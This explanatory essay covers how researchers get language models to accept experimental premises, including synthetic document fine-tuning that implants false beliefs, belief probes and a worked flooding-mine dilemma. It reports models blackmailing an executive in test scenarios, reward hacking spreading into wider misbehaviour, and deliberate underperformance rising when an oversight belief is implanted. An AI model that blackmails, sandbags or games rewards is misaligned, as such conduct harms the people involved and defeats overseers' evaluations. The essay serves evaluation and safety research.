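The design also doesn't prevent simpler problems, such as sensitivity to the order of the stories. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order affected its choice about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. In preliminary tests with GPT-4o, swapping the order changed the reported probability of a choice by about 28 percentage points when the model was close to undecided, compared with 11 when it was fairly sure.

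A moral dilemma can take the same form. The experimenter could describe one history in which an operator acted and one person died, and another in which nobody acted and five died, then ask which was worse. This removes any doubt about whether the action would work, but it changes the question. Someone can think the second history is worse and still think the operator should not have killed anyone.

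### Realistic settings

A premise is easier to accept if it would be unsurprising in real life. For example, a trial in which 90 per cent of patients recovered is easier to believe than a medicine that never fails, and it may work just as well for the experiment.

Telling the model that the situation is real is less promising. Sutradhar and Roger tried this with the blackmail scenario on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to believe facts in its prompt. The model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs without the statement, and in 8, 13 or 20 with it, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. None of these counts was clearly different from the result without the statement. The model rarely wrote that it was in a test anyway, so there was little disbelief to remove. Researchers can also suppress evaluation awareness inside a model, though it is hard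 to tell exactly what they are suppressing.

In a realistic scenario, an unlabeled premise can look like a user's mistake, so an experimenter studying how a model reasons or weighs outcomes should usually label the premise openly. A realistic setting is more useful for studying what the model would do if it thought the consequences were real.

### Training the premise in

For that purpose, acceptance may not be enough, and researchers have tried to make models believe false facts by training them on documents that treat the facts as true. This is called synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did it as follows, for example to teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F:

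1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including supporting details and consequences.
2. A language model used the description to propose types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote many documents of each type and revised them.
3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the trained model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
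4. They trained the model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 web pages, much as in its original training.

The documents don't have to look especially realistic. It matters more that they state the fact clearly and don't contradict one another.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the one that worked best. They then measured what they call belief depth in three ways.

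The first was generalisation, meaning whether the model used the fact when a question didn't mention it. For instance, they asked a model with the false belief about cakes to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the trained and the prompted models usually answered in line with the false fact, except on the most absurd facts.

To test how robust the beliefs were, the researchers told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The trained models mostly kept their beliefs, again except for some absurd ones, while the prompted models often gave theirs up. Longer reasoning made little difference to a trained Qwen model.

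Truth probes can test whether a model internally represents a premise as true. In one experiment, an ordinary probe classified the false facts as true in both the trained and the prompted models. A stricter probe, trained partly on implanted facts, still identified most of them as false. It missed only the most plausible facts in the trained models, such as invented events from after the model's original training.

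Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting fails to implant facts deeply. They are right about belief, but many experiments need only acceptance, and for those the result is fairly encouraging, because the prompted models used the fact in answering indirect questions about as well as the trained ones did. A model that accepted a premise only for the sake of argument should drop it when asked what it really thinks, so dropping it then isn't a fault. The prompts were unusually persuasive, though, and a one-line stipulation might not work as well.

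### Belief or pretence

Some tests of belief can't distinguish it from pretence. In a replication of an earlier set of four tests, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100 per cent on all four when instructed to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The replication then used a dangerous claim, that bleach is a good sports drink, on the theory that a model wouldn't endanger someone just to keep up a pretence. Neither training nor prompting made the model recommend bleach often. The instruction to pretend produced the highest rate, about 20 per cent. The training hadn't taught the claim well, so this is little evidence of whether the test would work on a model that had learned it.

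A model may also act on a belief because it has learned that its character holds it. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training the model on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. The trained model acted on harmless false beliefs more often when its instructions said that it was Qwen3 than when they said that it was Claude. It acted on false beliefs much less often when they could harm the user. When the researchers put documents in the prompt instead, the model learned that Qwen3 supposedly held the belief but didn't act on it.

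The model may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a role, which would also explain the result. Either way, a belief check is informative about an experiment only if both give the model the same instructions about who it is.

Passing tests of belief depth doesn't guarantee that a belief will work as intended, either. Models that learn in training to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored, can start to misbehave in other ways too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by first training Llama 3.3 70B on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed the idea, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

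Putting much the same message in the prompt during the later training did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can teach a model a new association but can't easily override an old one. An experimenter who wants to contradict something the model has learned thoroughly has the harder task of overriding an old association.

### Side effects of training

A trained model may recall an implanted fact when asked, but behave in an evaluation as if it had never been trained on it. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, report that this was one of their biggest problems at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Writing documents closer to the subject of the evaluation helped. Leaving out the marker and the ordinary web pages also helped, although it makes a model more likely to mention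 the fact where it isn't relevant.

When the training works, its effect can extend beyond a single prompt. In *Propensities Please* (2026), an implanted belief about oversight raised the rate of deliberate underperformance from 47 to 86 per cent across six altered versions of a scenario.

Training a belief into a model also changes other things about the model. In Højmark and Scheurer's experiments, between 2 and 10 per cent of one model's replies trailed off into nonsense. In the experiments with Qwen3-32B, the model became more confident about facts it hadn't learned, without becoming more accurate. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activations that reveal the subject.

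Sutradhar and Roger hoped to avoid training a new model for each fact by training one model to treat whatever fact its prompt supplied as true. After training on 10,000 other facts, Qwen3-8B acted on an unfamiliar false fact without citing the prompt in 86 per cent of its replies to simple questions, up from 9 per cent. The larger Qwen model also learned to follow the supplied facts, but before it received extra training not to cite the prompt, at most 20 per cent of its replies followed them without doing so.

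The larger model's blackmail results show how much the training itself can matter. The model blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs before this training and in 33 of 240 afterwards. An evaluator who tested only the trained model would have badly underestimated how often the original model blackmailed the executive. Anyone using this method should therefore also test a model trained in the same way on documents about an irrelevant topic.

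### The cost of deceiving models

Implanting a false belief is deception, even when the purpose is good. The best argument for it is that evaluators need to know what a model would do with a real chance to cause harm, and a false belief lets them find out without giving the model that chance. A model that knows about the practice may also hesitate to take a real opportunity to cause harm, in case it is a trap.

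Developers may sometimes need a model to believe them. For example, they might offer it something in return for revealing a hidden goal, or tell it that a person it is about to harm is real. The more often developers deceive their models, the less reason a model has to trust such statements. Claude Mythos 5 has already treated real people as part of a simulation, though nobody has shown that earlier deception caused this. If models have interests that matter morally, deceiving them without their consent also needs separate justification.

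No experiment has measured these drawbacks, so it is hard to say how much they should count. But an openly labelled supposition doesn't deceive anyone, and most research on how models reason or weigh outcomes can use one. It makes sense to keep deception for safety tests that depend on what the model believes.

### A 90 per cent chance of success

Suppose a prompt describes a flooding mine with N workers in the main tunnel and one in a side tunnel. If the operator does nothing, all N die and the worker in the side tunnel lives. Diverting the water into the side tunnel will kill the worker there and has a 90 per cent chance of saving the N workers. If the diversion fails, all the workers die. The model has to say whether the operator should divert the water.

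The experimenter varies N, swaps the order of the options, and repeats everything with a 45 per cent chance. Since adding or changing a probability can affect a model's apparent values as well as its beliefs, the prompt explains that only the chance and the number of workers differ between versions.

A second question involves no killing. The model chooses between an action with the stated chance of saving 20 workers and one that is certain to save M workers. If its choices depend only on the expected number of survivors, they should switch at M = 20q. The table shows where they would switch under different explanations, first for a stated chance of 90 per cent and then for 45 per cent.

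| Explanation | Switches at N = | Switches at M = |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the stated chance and counts a death it causes as 9 | 10, then 20 | 18, then 9 |
| Substitutes its own estimate of 30 per cent and counts that death as 3 | 10 both times | 6 both times |
| Assumes half the stated chance and counts that death as 4.5 | 10, then 20 | 9, then 4.5 |
| Accepts the stated chance but would never divert the water | Never | 18, then 9 |
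| Is indifferent to the numbers | No clear switch | No clear switch |

The first three models look identical if the experimenter uses only the 90 per cent version of the dilemma. An experimenter who assumed they had accepted the premise would conclude that each counts a death it causes as 9, which is right for only one of them. Halving the stated chance reveals which model uses its own estimate, and the second question reveals which one halves any chance it is given.

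A low value of M could also mean that the model accepts the odds but prefers a sure thing. To check, the experimenter can ask in a separate conversation how many people would die if 100 mines flooded like this, each with 20 workers in the main tunnel, and every operator diverted the water. A model that accepts the 90 per cent should answer 300, while one that substitutes an estimate of 30 per cent should answer 1,500. An answer of 300 would make a preference for a sure thing the more likely explanation, although the model might have done the arithmetic without accepting the odds.

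An even split at N = 10 is evidence that the model is weighing the numbers only if it usually refuses to divert the water when N is smaller and usually agrees when N is larger. If the split is even at every N, the numbers aren't affecting the choice. A model that always picks the first option will also split evenly when the two orders are averaged, so the experimenter has to look at each order separately. If the model replies that nobody could know the odds in a flooding mine, it has explicitly rejected the premise, unless it then answers using the 90 per cent anyway.
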